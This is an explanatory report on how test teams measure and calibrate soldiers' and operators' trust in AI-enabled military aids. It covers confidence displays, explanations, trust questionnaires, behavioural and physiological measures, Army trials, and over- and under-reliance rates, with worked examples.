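Knowing a system's limits may also soften the effect of a failure on trust. Proctor (2023), in *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles*, cites several experiments that support this, although in his own small trials with driverless pods at Jaguar Land Rover, passengers' trust fell after a staged near-collision and recovered with further rides. A briefing can prepare people only for failures that testers know about. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, distinguish a system's limits from malfunctions, which are sudden errors in conditions it should be able to handle. A driver who has learned that the camera fails in fog may be less ready for a failure in sunshine.

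Soldiers deciding whether to shoot need to know how often an identification aid fails, as well as where it fails. Canadian researchers studied a simulated aid in which a device on a soldier's rifle sends a query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the target may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. Suppose half the people a soldier meets are friends, and enemies never answer. If transponders fail 10 per cent of the time, one in 11 of those who do not answer is a friend. If they fail half the time, one in three is. A soldier who does not know the failure rate cannot judge how dangerous it is to assume that a target who does not answer is an enemy.

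Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three experiments with combat identification aids. Participants did not necessarily trust the aid as much as its reliability warranted, but their trust guided how they used it. In the third experiment, the researchers showed the aid's reliability as a graphic that visibly degraded, and participants became better at telling friends from enemies. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display integrated the reliability information than when it showed it separately. Reliability information may therefore help soldiers more if they see it on the sight as they decide than if they get it in a briefing.

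Jamieson, who has studied automated targeting with the Canadian defence laboratory, suggests in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot?* that designers could put effort into communicating how reliable a targeting aid is instead of trying to make it perfect. That would help only if testers have measured its reliability in the conditions the soldiers will face. If friendly troops' transponders failed 10 per cent of the time on a dry range but fail half the time in wet woodland, clearly displaying the first figure would make soldiers more willing to fire on their own side.

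### When a live confidence display helps

A live display can warn the operator when the system is performing poorly, while a handbook gives only averages. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which a display showed a system's current confidence and how it had changed over time. People's trust matched the system better than when they knew only its overall reliability. Taylor also describes work by Okamura and Yamada, who tested four kinds of cue about the quality of the automation. All four improved calibration. They advise designers to show a cue only when trust clearly needs correcting, since people may stop noticing one that is always present.

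Taylor's team designed a display for pilots who supervise an autonomous aircraft in a dogfight while doing other tasks. In a virtual-reality cockpit, the display showed whether the aircraft was attacking or defending, warned of violent manoeuvres, and estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the attack-or-defence indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was defending. The win estimate was hard to compute, and Taylor concluded that it would be useful only if it was reliable. The autonomous system also updated its assessments several times a second, so the display had to present them slowly enough for people to follow.

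A display that shows the aircraft's estimated chance of winning an engagement adds to the testing a programme has to do, because testers must check the estimate like any other claim. If it is well calibrated, the aircraft should win about three-quarters of the engagements in which the display shows 75 per cent. If it wins 30 of 40, the true rate could still be anywhere from 59 to 87 per cent. Testers would need a similar number of trials for every other value on the display, in each important kind of engagement.

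In the experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, one model reported at least 80 per cent confidence in every prediction but got only 11 of the first 20 right. Before participants learned the result, they judged the predictions about 7 percentage points more likely to be correct than did people who saw the same predictions with lower confidence scores, a large effect of 0.72 standard deviations. The effect on how often people followed the model was only 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance, and the scores had no detectable effect on reported trust. Stating the model's accuracy as 90 per cent instead of 60 changed belief in the predictions less than the confidence scores did, but had a clearer effect on reported trust and on how often people followed the model.

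An overconfident display can thus mislead operators before it visibly changes what they do. In their coloured-dot experiment, Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to discount overconfident scores if they see the correct answer each time, but operators in the field often do not see it. Some people may also be better at using the scores than others, since Rechkemmer and Yin cite evidence that this ability depends partly on skill in mathematics and logic.

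Even accurate confidence scores can fail to warn the operator about the most dangerous errors. The threat-recognition aid can attach a score to each vehicle it marks, but not to one it misses. To warn the operator about misses, the display would have to estimate how well the aid detects vehicles in the current conditions. For example, it might show that the aid has missed one in ten vehicles under similar tree cover.

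That estimate depends on evidence from similar conditions. For *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that compares the user's estimated trust with an estimate of the system's trustworthiness and responds when the two differ too much. In 15 sessions on hiring, financial and legal tasks, they found that the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the specific task. An automated vehicle with the same design would enter the mountain pass displaying a figure based on lowland driving, and would lower it only after something had gone wrong.

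### When explanations help

Many designers also have a system explain its output, hoping that operators will recognise a bad recommendation by its bad reasons. Explanations can raise trust without making that trust more accurate. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) varied how accurate a text classifier was and how faithfully its explanations reflected its actual workings. Accuracy had the stronger influence on trust. People reported the same average trust in the most accurate classifier whether its explanations were faithful or not.

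Other results are mixed. Rechkemmer and Yin cite work by Lai and Tan in which explanations significantly increased trust in a model that detected deception. Yin and colleagues describe experiments in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others found no evidence that letting people see a model's workings changed their willingness to follow it. Seeing the workings did affect how well people could tell when the model had made a mistake, an effect that a tester who measured only trust would have missed.

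In the sessions that Ding and colleagues examined, the chatbot's rules called for explanations when a user trusted it too much. Corrections seemed to work better, narrowing the gap between the two estimates in all six cases where they followed overtrust. Six cases without a comparison group are weak evidence, and the estimate for the machine came from an observer's judgements. But a plausible reason for the result is that a correction shows the user that an answer was wrong, while an explanation may give him another reason to believe it.

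An explanation is more useful if the operator can check it against something other than the system. If the threat-recognition aid outlines the shape it classified as a gun turret, the operator can zoom in and see that the shape is a tractor's exhaust pipe. If the aid reports only that the object's features match those of a military vehicle, the operator has nothing to check.

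## Measuring operators' trust in a test event

Operators form beliefs about what a system will do from experience, briefings and displays. To measure those beliefs, a test team first has to know which decision the measurement will inform. It then has to choose who takes part, what to ask them and when. It also has to record which trial each answer concerns, because trust formed on one mission may not apply to the next.

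In an April 2024 framework for human systems integration testing, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which writes testing guidance for military AI, described how to measure operators' trust. The office recommends measuring it across operational conditions, in both new and experienced operators, with a combination of behaviour, surveys and interviews. Trust is one of 13 subjects the framework covers, along with workload, usability and how well operators know the system's limits. The Department of Defense drew on the framework in its February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems.

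### Starting from the decision

Suppose a brigade wants to use the threat-recognition aid on forest missions, where it misses about one vehicle in ten. When the aid marks nothing, the drone's operator can fly on or spend a few minutes reviewing the video himself. The commander must decide whether to leave that choice to operators or order a review after every pass over forest. To decide, he needs to know whether operators with standard training expect more misses over forest than over open ground.

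Before a search, the test team could ask each operator, "If there were 100 vehicles in the forest you are about to search, how many would the aid find?" and later compare the answer with the aid's record. This would be better than asking, "Do you trust the aid?" An operator might say yes to that because the aid is usually right when it marks a vehicle, or because he has flown only over farmland, and neither reason shows how many vehicles he expects it to find in the forest.

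Before the trials, the team and the commander should agree on which answers would change his decision. If operators expect about 90 over forest and nearly 100 over open ground, he might leave the choice to them. If they expect nearly 100 over both, he might order the reviews or ask for more training.

An operator can also give the right number for the wrong reason. He may think the aid performs poorly on small vehicles when it actually performs poorly under closed canopy. The framework therefore recommends examining operators' mental models (their ideas of how the system works) and checking how well these predict its behaviour. The team could give each operator a map before the sortie and ask him to shade the areas where he expects misses.

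In its guidebook, the Department of Defense lists human measures for testing teams of people and machines, including trust, trust calibration, automation bias and algorithm aversion, which is a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is good. The department warns that test outcomes alone are not enough, because trials cover too few conditions, and asks testers to find out whether people and machines made their decisions for valid reasons. For example, an operator who finds a vehicle that a detection aid missed is probably more likely to find the next one if he reviewed the video because he knew the aid was weak under trees than if he was looking for a place to land.

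### Choosing the operators

The framework advises testers to judge the quality of training on representative users rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews (those picked for their skill). The same advice applies to trust. A contractor's pilot who has watched the aid fail for a year knows where it fails, so his trust may match its performance closely, but this isn't evidence that the trust of a corporal with two days' training will too.

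New operators base their expectations mostly on the briefing, while experienced ones also draw on their own missions, perhaps flown with an older version of the software. If only the new operators expect too much of the system over forest, the briefing probably needs improving. If only the experienced ones do, good results over easier ground may have misled them, and a better briefing for newcomers would not help. A team that reports one average for both groups cannot tell which problem it has.

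Trust ratings vary widely between people, so a small group gives only a rough average. If ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average from 12 operators has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 13 points. With 48 operators, the margin is about 6 points.

The commander mainly wants a comparison between forest and open ground, which takes fewer people if every operator flies over both. Some people rate everything high and others rate everything low, but this matters less when the team compares each operator's own two ratings. If the differences between those ratings have a standard deviation of 12 points, 12 operators are enough to measure the average difference to within about 8 points. Only half of them should fly over forest first, because a miss there could lower their later ratings over open ground.

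Additional ratings from the same operators add much less information than ratings from new operators. If twelve operators each give ten ratings and the correlation between one person's ratings is 0.6, the correction used for trials on the same sortie reduces the 120 ratings to the equivalent of about 19 independent ones. Repeated ratings are still useful for tracking how each person's trust changes.

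### Choosing a questionnaire

According to *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), defence researchers could until recently learn about trust only by watching how much people relied on a system. A questionnaire is a more direct way to measure trust. People rate how much they agree with each of its statements, called items.

To validate a questionnaire, researchers look for groups of items that people tend to answer alike. They call each group a factor and treat it as a sign that its items measure the same thing. They also check whether the scores relate to other measures, such as intention to use the system, in the way trust should. The table compares a scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, a recent short form of it, and the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses developed.

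| Questionnaire | Items | What the scores cover | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues' scale | 12 | Trust and distrust | Widely used since 2000, with a full validation for AI in 2025 |
| Short form of that scale | 3 | Overall trust | Tested alongside the full scale in 2025 |
| TOAST | 9 | Understanding (4 items) and performance (5 items) | Initial studies with separate military-affiliated and civilian samples |

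Jian and colleagues asked people to describe trust and to rate how closely various words related to trust and distrust, then wrote questionnaire items based on the results. Some items concern suspicion or wariness of the system, and others concern confidence in it.

Testers often reverse the distrust answers and average all 12, but this can hide a mixed opinion. Suppose an operator gives 6 out of 7 to all seven trust items and all five distrust items. Each distrust answer becomes a 2 when reversed, so his average is 4.3, close to the neutral score of 4. He may trust the aid's marks but be deeply suspicious when it marks nothing, which is sensible over forest. Or he may simply have ticked the same box all the way down. If the team reports the two factors separately, it will at least see that it needs to ask him.

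Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, raised the possibility that this questionnaire biases people's answers towards trust. The harm depends on how the team uses the score. If the questionnaire adds half a point to everybody's rating, the team can still compare trust in forest with trust on open ground. But if the team required average trust above 5 before fielding, some systems would pass only because of the extra half point.

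Researchers used the scale for a quarter of a century without comprehensively validating it. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) did so in two studies covering a range of AI applications, and found the scale to be a valid measure of trust in AI. It also tested the three-item form, which is for situations where answering 12 items would interrupt people too often.

TOAST's developers instead criticized older scales for the many items that describe a system as if it had intentions, for example by calling it deceptive. Operators disliked these items when the system was a fairly simple machine, and gave poor data. TOAST covers how well operators think they understand the system and how well they think it performs.

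Operators with the same total score can need different remedies, depending on how they score on the two factors. Suppose one operator gives 6 to each of the four understanding items and 3 to each of the five performance items. Another gives 3 to each understanding item and a total of 27 to the performance items. Both score 39. The first thinks he knows the aid well and has a low opinion of it. The second thinks it works well but admits that he doesn't know what it can do, so he is the one who needs more training. However, an operator can feel that he understands a system and be wrong, so the team still needs the map exercise.

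Military testers often want to reword a general questionnaire to suit their system. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that changing parts of a validated scale can easily undo its validation. A team can avoid this by keeping the original items together and unchanged, adding its own questions about forests, fratricide or radio traffic as a second set, and reporting the two sets separately.

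Researchers wrote the older scales to measure trust between people or trust in automation. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) cautions that these scales may miss aspects of trust particular to teams in which people and autonomous systems share the work. For instance, an operator may trust the aid to find vehicles but not to hand the search back at a sensible moment.

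### When to ask, and how often

A questionnaire before training shows what operators expect of the system from its reputation. A second one after training shows how the training changed those expectations, and a third at the end of the event shows the effect of using the system. A full questionnaire suits these few occasions, when operators have time to think and the team wants to know why their trust is high or low.

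During the missions, asking a single question repeatedly is usually better than using a longer form. With a nine-item form after each of 20 sorties, each operator would give 180 answers instead of 20, and by the end many will be ticking boxes without thinking. The single question can also show when trust changed. If an operator's rating falls from 80 to 50 after the seventh sortie, the team can look at what happened on it, whereas forms from the beginning and end of the week would show only that the operator's trust fell.

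If trust is measured with a single question, an operator who misreads it gives a wrong score, whereas averaging several items tends to reduce the effect of one misreading. One rating also cannot distinguish an operator who thinks the aid performs badly from one who does not understand it. Teams can use the full form at the beginning and end of the event, and repeat the single question in between to track how trust changes.

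Survey fatigue is hard to see in the results because tired people still produce scores. The distrust items in Jian and colleagues' scale help testers detect it, since an operator who agrees that a system is both harmful and dependable is probably not reading the items. TOAST has no distrust items, so an operator who gives 6 to every item may be tired or may mean it. Falling variation between answers, very quick completion and blank comment boxes are warning signs. The best remedy is to ask fewer questions, which is easier if the team has already decided which answers could affect the commander's decision.

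The meaning of a trust rating also depends on when the team asks for it. Before a sortie, the rating is the operator's prediction about that sortie. Afterwards, it reflects what the operator saw. If the team has just shown the operator two vehicles the aid missed, it reflects those misses too. All three ratings can be useful, but a team that records only "day 4, trust 62" cannot tell which one it has.

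Each answer therefore needs a record of the operator, the sortie, the software version, the terrain, and whether the operator answered before the flight, after the flight or after the debriefing. The record should also include what the aid got right and wrong, and which errors the operator could have seen. Suppose his trust stays at 85 after a sortie on which the aid missed three vehicles. He had no reason to change his mind if nobody told him about them, but the same score would be cause for concern if he had watched the replay.

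In the optionally piloted aircraft study by Wang and colleagues, specialists rated trust afterwards from video. This let them examine moments when no pilot could have filled in a form, such as the last seconds before landing. But only five specialists gave ratings, and they based them partly on the behaviour in the videos. A short spoken rating from the pilot before take-off and before the descent would have provided an independent measure to compare with the video.

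### What behaviour can show

Behavioural measures avoid the problems of self-report, and instruments can often record them without interrupting anyone. The main measures are how often an operator accepts, overrides or checks the system's output, and how long the operator takes to intervene when the system goes wrong. Each needs careful interpretation before it counts as evidence of reliance, let alone trust.

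Acceptance is the easiest measure to overstate. Suppose an operator judges 100 objects himself, then sees the aid's opinion and gives a final answer. His first answers match the aid's on 85 objects, and he changes his answer to match the aid on ten of the other 15. His final answers match the aid's on 95 objects, but 85 of those would have matched without it. The better measure of his reliance is the ten changes in 15 disagreements, or 67 per cent. In a live mission he may never state his own judgement first, in which case the team cannot separate agreement from reliance.

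How often operators override a system depends on their instructions as well as on their trust in it. In 2023, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, flew an AI-controlled fighter, the X-62A, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. It reported that the safety pilots on board never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The pilots may have trusted the AI, or the aircraft may never have come close to the limits at which they were instructed to take over.

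Checking shows more about doubt, but only when the operator can choose whether to check. If orders require him to review every video, he'll do so whatever he believes. The team also has to decide what counts as a check, because an operator can open the right reading without taking it in, as in the Berlin spacecraft experiments. Asking him afterwards what he saw can help the team tell whether he took it in.

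Average time to intervene becomes misleading if the team drops the trials in which the crew did not intervene. Suppose the team stages ten faults on the automated vehicle, and a safety driver takes over after ten seconds if the crew has not acted. The crew intervenes in seven trials, after four seconds on average, and does nothing in the other three. An average of four seconds leaves out the three worst cases. Counting each of those as at least ten seconds gives an average of at least 5.8 seconds, and reporting that the crew failed to act in three of ten trials is clearer still.

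None of these measures identifies trust by itself, since the same behaviour can have several causes. An operator with three radios to answer may accept the aid's result because he has no time to review the video, and as his workload grows he may rely more on a system he distrusts. Poor controls can have the opposite effect, making an operator do by hand a task he would trust the machine to do.

The framework advises testers to measure workload in normal conditions and, within safety limits, in abnormal ones. They can use these measurements to separate the effects of workload from those of trust. Each operator flies some sorties with little radio traffic and others with a lot. If he reviews nearly every forest video when he is free and almost none when he is busy, workload explains much of the change. If he rarely reviews them even when he has nothing else to do, trust in the aid becomes a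 more likely explanation, although boredom or laziness could produce the same behavior. Interviewing him while the video plays is the easiest way to find out the reason.

### What the body adds

Physiological measures include heart rate, sweating, eye movements and the electrical activity of the brain. Testers can record them continuously, without relying on operators to admit doubt. But many things other than distrust also change them. A pilot's heart rate, for example, rises with acceleration, heat, workload and enjoyment.

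DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which also produced the X-62A dogfights, used such measures in a jet trainer. The agency said in 2021 that an evaluation pilot sat in the rear while a safety pilot in front made the control inputs an AI generated. From the back seat, it looked as if the AI was flying. Sensors recorded the evaluation pilot's physical responses, and researchers compared how long he looked outside to check on the aircraft with how long he spent on a separate battle-management task.

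The second task makes this a better measure of reliance than the sensors alone. Each time the pilot looks up to check, he interrupts work he is supposed to be doing, so his checks are more likely to reflect doubt. They might also reflect curiosity, airsickness or a dull display. To separate these causes, a team could have the same pilot sit through the same manoeuvres twice, once believing that an AI is flying and once believing that a person is. The motion and workload would be similar, so a consistent difference in his glances or heart rate would be better evidence of what he thinks of the AI.

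This equipment takes time to fit and requires experts to interpret its data. The framework recommends measuring situational awareness (an operator's grasp of what is going on around him) with more than self-report, but advises programmes not to promise such measures unless they will have adequate resources. The same advice suits physiological measures of trust, because a poorly fitted heart monitor gives a team no more information than a carefully timed question would.

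### Why not measure reliance and ignore trust?

If accidents depend on what operators do rather than on how much they say they trust the system, testers might not need questionnaires. This view is close to the framework's definition, under which trust is properly calibrated if reliance matches the system's performance. An overloaded operator who distrusts a good system but leaves it running is well calibrated by that definition, and a tester would not need to ask what he believes.

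The reason operators do or don't review forest videos matters because the commander will send them on missions with workloads different from the trial's. If he wanted to know only whether they review the videos under the trial's workload, counting reviews would mostly be enough, and the team could skip the paperwork.

Suppose two operators each skip the video review on 80 per cent of forest passes during a busy exercise. One rates his trust in the aid at 85 and thinks it misses hardly anything. The other rates it at 30 and says he had no time. On a quiet mission, the second will probably review the videos, while the first will probably keep skipping them. Adding a crew member to answer the radio would solve the second operator's problem but do little for the first, who needs to see the vehicles the aid missed.

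Some evidence suggests that ratings predict reliance. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, scores on both the full scale and its short form predicted whether people intended to rely on an AI's recommendations. People may not act on that intention, particularly in a vehicle under fire. A programme can test whether ratings predict its own operators' behaviour by collecting ratings and behaviour on one set of sorties, then using them to predict reviews on another set with a different workload. If the ratings do not improve on a prediction from past behaviour alone, the team has good reason to drop them.

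An Army experiment with robotic combat vehicles illustrates how each kind of evidence is incomplete. Soldiers in a crewed vehicle worked with an armed, uncrewed one in live-fire gunnery and training exercises. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* found that the teams often achieved qualifying gunnery scores, yet crew members reported only low to moderate trust. They chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the technology even after substantial training.

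The gunnery scores alone could have given a commander too favorable an impression of how well the soldiers and the autonomy worked together, because a good score partly measures the soldiers' own skill when they do much of the work by hand. The record of manual control shows that they did, but not why. They may have distrusted the automated functions, found the controls awkward, or kept to old habits. Low use may also cause low trust, because soldiers who rarely use a function have little chance to learn that it works. Interviews would help distinguish these explanations, as would a trial in which crews have to use the automated functions for a while before they are free to choose.

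### What the Army learned from 114 soldiers

The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which the Pentagon set up in 2023, runs the largest effort to measure soldiers' trust in armed autonomous systems. The centre assigned an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal to develop trust measures for AI-enabled weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry.

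| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four kinds of drone and watched live drops | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot | Afterwards |
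| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks | Before and after training, and after platoon and company missions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises | Before and after training, and after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from a drone and 6 trained on an armed robot | Before and after training, and after using the weapon |

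The trust scores from these events mean quite different things. At the table-top exercise, soldiers gave opinions about weapons that might exist in 2040. Their answers may help designers, but they describe expectations rather than trust formed through use. The force-on-force exercise comes closest to the procedure a test team would want, because soldiers answered at four points as they gained experience. However, only 11 of the 18 soldiers belonged to the platoon that trained with the armed drone and used it throughout.

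The live-fire event was the only one in which the researchers deliberately varied how well the weapon worked. They divided the 18 drone users into three groups that experienced different levels of success, which should show whether soldiers' trust follows the system's performance. But the event ended when all three drones had broken, giving the soldiers a reason to lose trust that was unrelated to their group. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators managed to align the weapon's sights and finish a round of practice. Equipment failures like these are one reason live trials need more participants than a tidy plan suggests.

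Mezzacappa and colleagues thought general trust questionnaires were unsuited to battle. Researchers had validated them mostly with civilians or young military personnel with little field experience, and none of the items dealt with killing the wrong person. With advice from an experienced major and sergeant, the team wrote questions that compared the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire, protecting a flank and avoiding friendly fire.

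Soldiers can answer such questions without much explanation, but their answers depend on their opinion of the comrade as well as the robot. A soldier who would rather have the robot than a comrade guard a flank may think highly of the robot or poorly of the comrade. If he changes platoons, his answer could change even if his opinion of the robot has not.

The researchers found four factors in the answers from three of the events. The first was whether the system worked and followed the mission plan, the second was whether it was negligent or dangerous, and the third was how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because positive questions about trust counted against it. The researchers doubted that this version measured trust clearly, and suspected that some questions were confusing or double-barrelled, meaning that they asked about two things at once. For example, a soldier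 who thinks a robot is accurate but dangerous has no good answer to a question about whether it is accurate and safe.

The small sample is another possible cause. The three events had 67 soldiers in total, and several answers from one soldier provide less information than answers from several soldiers. With so few people, the items could easily group differently in the next sample. The researchers plan to revise the questionnaire. Until they have validated a new version, a test team would do better to use TOAST unchanged and ask the battlefield questions separately.

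The recordings may prove more useful than the scores. Researchers lived alongside soldiers for a month, from before the soldiers trained on the new equipment until after the mock battles of the force-on-force exercise. They put audio recorders on commanders and operators, body cameras on operators, and cameras on tripods around them. They also built the virtual environment from the terrain of the earlier exercises and the problems and mistakes they saw in the field, so that other soldiers could face similar difficulties under conditions the researchers controlled.

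The researchers have shown that a team can collect questionnaires, conversations and video in a mock battle without stopping it. Testers can then go back to the minute when an operator took over from the drone, hear what he told his commander, and compare it with the rating he gave afterwards. The data from the 114 soldiers were still being analysed in 2025, so there is no finding yet on how much infantry trust armed robots, or whether that trust is deserved.

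## Judging whether trust matches performance

An operator's trust in a system, rated at 85 out of 100, may be justified or badly misplaced. Testers can tell only by comparing the rating with how well the system performed, what the operator did with its output, and how well the operator would have done without it.

### Why a trust score is not enough

Trust scores are only a rough guide to reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire answers about trusting an AI explained about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Frequent reliance is also undesirable when the advice is bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may rate a system highly just because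 it tends to agree with them.

Reliance can also change while trust stays the same. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with an AI's advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, participants who saw explanations of the advice corrected themselves 39 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for those who saw none. The difference was only just statistically significant. Average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with explanations and 4.45 without, so a team using only the questionnaires would have reported no effect.

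Testers need to record each operator's decision as well as the conditions and the system's errors. They also need to measure how accurate operators are without the system in the same conditions, because an operator who accepts a wrong output is no worse off if they would have made the same mistake alone.

Testers can use these records to calculate over-reliance, the share of the system's wrong outputs that operators accept, and under-reliance, the share of its correct outputs that they reject.

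### The same operators on two terrains

Suppose a version of the threat-recognition aid labels each vehicle in a drone's video as military or civilian, and the operator accepts or rejects the label. There are only two labels, so rejecting a wrong one always gives the right answer. Without the aid, operators are 95 per cent correct on either terrain. Testers run 100 trials with the aid on each terrain.

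| | Open ground | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels from the aid | 99 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Over-reliance (wrong labels accepted) | 1 of 1 | 8 of 10 |
| Under-reliance (correct labels rejected) | 1 of 99 | 4 of 90 |
| Labels accepted overall | 99% | 94% |
| Accuracy of operator and aid together | 98% | 88% |
| Accuracy of operators alone | 95% | 95% |

Over forest, operators accepted 86 correct labels and rejected two wrong ones, for a total of 88 right answers. The aid improved their accuracy by 3 percentage points on open ground and reduced it by 7 over forest. Its error rate was ten times as high over forest, but operators accepted its labels almost as often as on open ground. If acceptance reflects trust, their trust hardly changed with the terrain.

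Pooling the results would hide this. Across all 200 trials, the aid was right 94.5 per cent of the time and operators accepted 96.5 per cent of its labels, so their trust would appear very well calibrated.

The forest result is also worse than the aid's 90 per cent. Operators who chose at random between the aid's label and their own judgement would have scored between 90 and 95 per cent. The operators actually tested either deferred to the aid on the wrong vehicles or looked less carefully once they had seen a label. The table cannot show which, because it does not include each operator's judgement before seeing the label.

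Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, also found that a team's results need not fall between those of the person and the machine. They simulated a vehicle crossing a mined area while a drone scanned the roads ahead. The AI judged the drone's footage faster than the human did, but its accuracy varied more with terrain. Results depended on how the human and AI shared the work, on the environment, and on the interaction between these factors. For some ways of sharing the work, even enlarging the map while keeping the same density of mines changed relative performance considerably. The humans were simulated too, so the study cannot predict what soldiers would do, but it gives testers a reason to try each way of sharing the work in each environment.

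### Letting operators leave the system off

Accepting a system's output is good evidence of trust only if the operator could have chosen not to use it. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland research laboratory, describes trust as a user's willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions "if given a choice". Planners take that choice away when they order crews to use an aid on every sortie. They have a practical reason to do so, since a sortie with the aid switched off is expensive and produces no data about the aid. But the acceptance rate then partly measures how well crews follow orders.

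Operators may stop using a system after it is fielded. ARLIS recounts that DARPA tried several times to automate the planning of air operations, but the programme that equips air operations centres did not adopt the tools. Anecdotally, a main reason was that operators did not understand or trust the tools' plans. A trial that required planners to use the software could have missed this problem.

A team can collect reliable data on the aid and still learn what operators choose. It could randomly assign a third of the forest trials to operators working alone, a third to operators who must keep the aid on, and a third to operators who may switch it off. Comparing the first two groups shows whether the aid helps, and the third shows whether operators know when it does. In the example, operators who understood the aid would leave it on over open ground and switch it off over forest.

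The team should judge the aid by the trials in which they assigned it at random. Comparing free-choice trials with and without the aid could be misleading, because if operators switch it on mainly for vehicles they find hard to identify, it will seem to make their performance worse.

Operators must also have a real choice about whether to use the aid. If restarting it takes ten minutes, or a senior officer has told the crew how much it cost, leaving it on is weak evidence of trust. Where a function is too dangerous to switch off, such as automatic stabilisation, testers can instead let the operator decide which tasks to hand over or whether to act on the system's advice.

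### Why reliance should not simply match reliability

Many definitions of calibration compare how often people rely on a system with how often it works. Mehrotra and colleagues trace this approach to an early study that defined trust calibration as the relation between user reliance and system reliability. The Pentagon's framework for human systems integration testing similarly calls trust calibrated when reliance matches performance. An operator who took this literally would accept 90 per cent of the labels from an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, which is usually a poor policy.

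Suppose the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, the operator is right 70 per cent of the time, and he cannot tell which of the aid's labels are wrong. If he always follows the aid, he is right 90 per cent of the time. If he instead matches his reliance to the aid's reliability, by following it on a random 90 per cent of vehicles and judging the rest himself, his accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70%, or 88 per cent, which is 2 percentage points lower.

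The forest operators are right 95 per cent of the time alone, so if they can't tell when the aid is wrong, they do best to ignore it. Matching would give them only 90.5 per cent. The best rate of reliance on the same aid can therefore be 100 per cent for one operator and zero for another. Schemmer and colleagues, citing work by Talone, likewise argue that people who can't detect the errors should always follow either the aid or their own judgement, whichever performs better on average.

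An operator who can sometimes tell when the aid is wrong can do better with it than either would alone. If the operator alone is right on 70 per cent of vehicles, the aid is right on 90 per cent, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 3 per cent. An operator who always knew which judgement to believe would then be right on 97 per cent.

The harm done by errors matters as well. Suppose that one in ten of the aid's "civilian" labels over forest is wrong, that a closer look always reveals the truth, and that missing a military vehicle does 20 times as much harm as the delay from a closer look. Accepting ten such labels leads on average to one miss, which does as much harm as 20 delays, while checking all ten causes only ten delays. The operator should therefore check every one, although nine in ten are right. If only one label in 100 is wrong over open ground, accepting 100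 labels does as much harm on average as 20 delays, while checking them causes 100, so he should accept them.

The rule that trust should match performance works better for beliefs than for actions. An operator should expect a 90 per cent reliable aid to be right about 90 times in 100. How the operator should use it also depends on their own skill, the harm each error would cause and any signs that the aid is failing.

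### How much operators rely, and on which cases

Over-reliance and under-reliance rates can contradict a team's overall result. On open ground, operators accepted the only wrong label, so their over-reliance rate was 100 per cent. Yet they scored below the aid's 99 per cent because they also rejected some correct labels. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out this kind of contradiction in published research and proposes measures that avoid it.

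One framework defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when their answers differ. It then compares the person's results with those of an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how often the person and the AI are right in each situation, and chooses between their answers.

Suppose the 70 per cent operator and the 90 per cent aid each label 100 vehicles. Both are right on 63, both are wrong on three, and they disagree on the other 34.

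| Tree cover | Disagreements | Aid right | Operator right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed canopy | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Thin cover | 26 | 25 | 1 |

Guo and colleagues' baseline is the score from always following the more accurate of the operator and the aid. Here that is the aid, which gives 90 right answers. Their benchmark is the best score possible with the information available. If tree cover is the only clue, the operator does best by keeping their own answer under closed canopy and following the aid elsewhere, which gives 63 + 6 + 25 = 94 right answers. Using both the operator and the aid can therefore add at most four right answers to the aid's score alone.

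One operator follows the aid in all 34 disagreements and gets 90 right. A rational decision-maker who had to follow the aid every time could do no better, so the whole shortfall of four comes from over-relying on it. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss.

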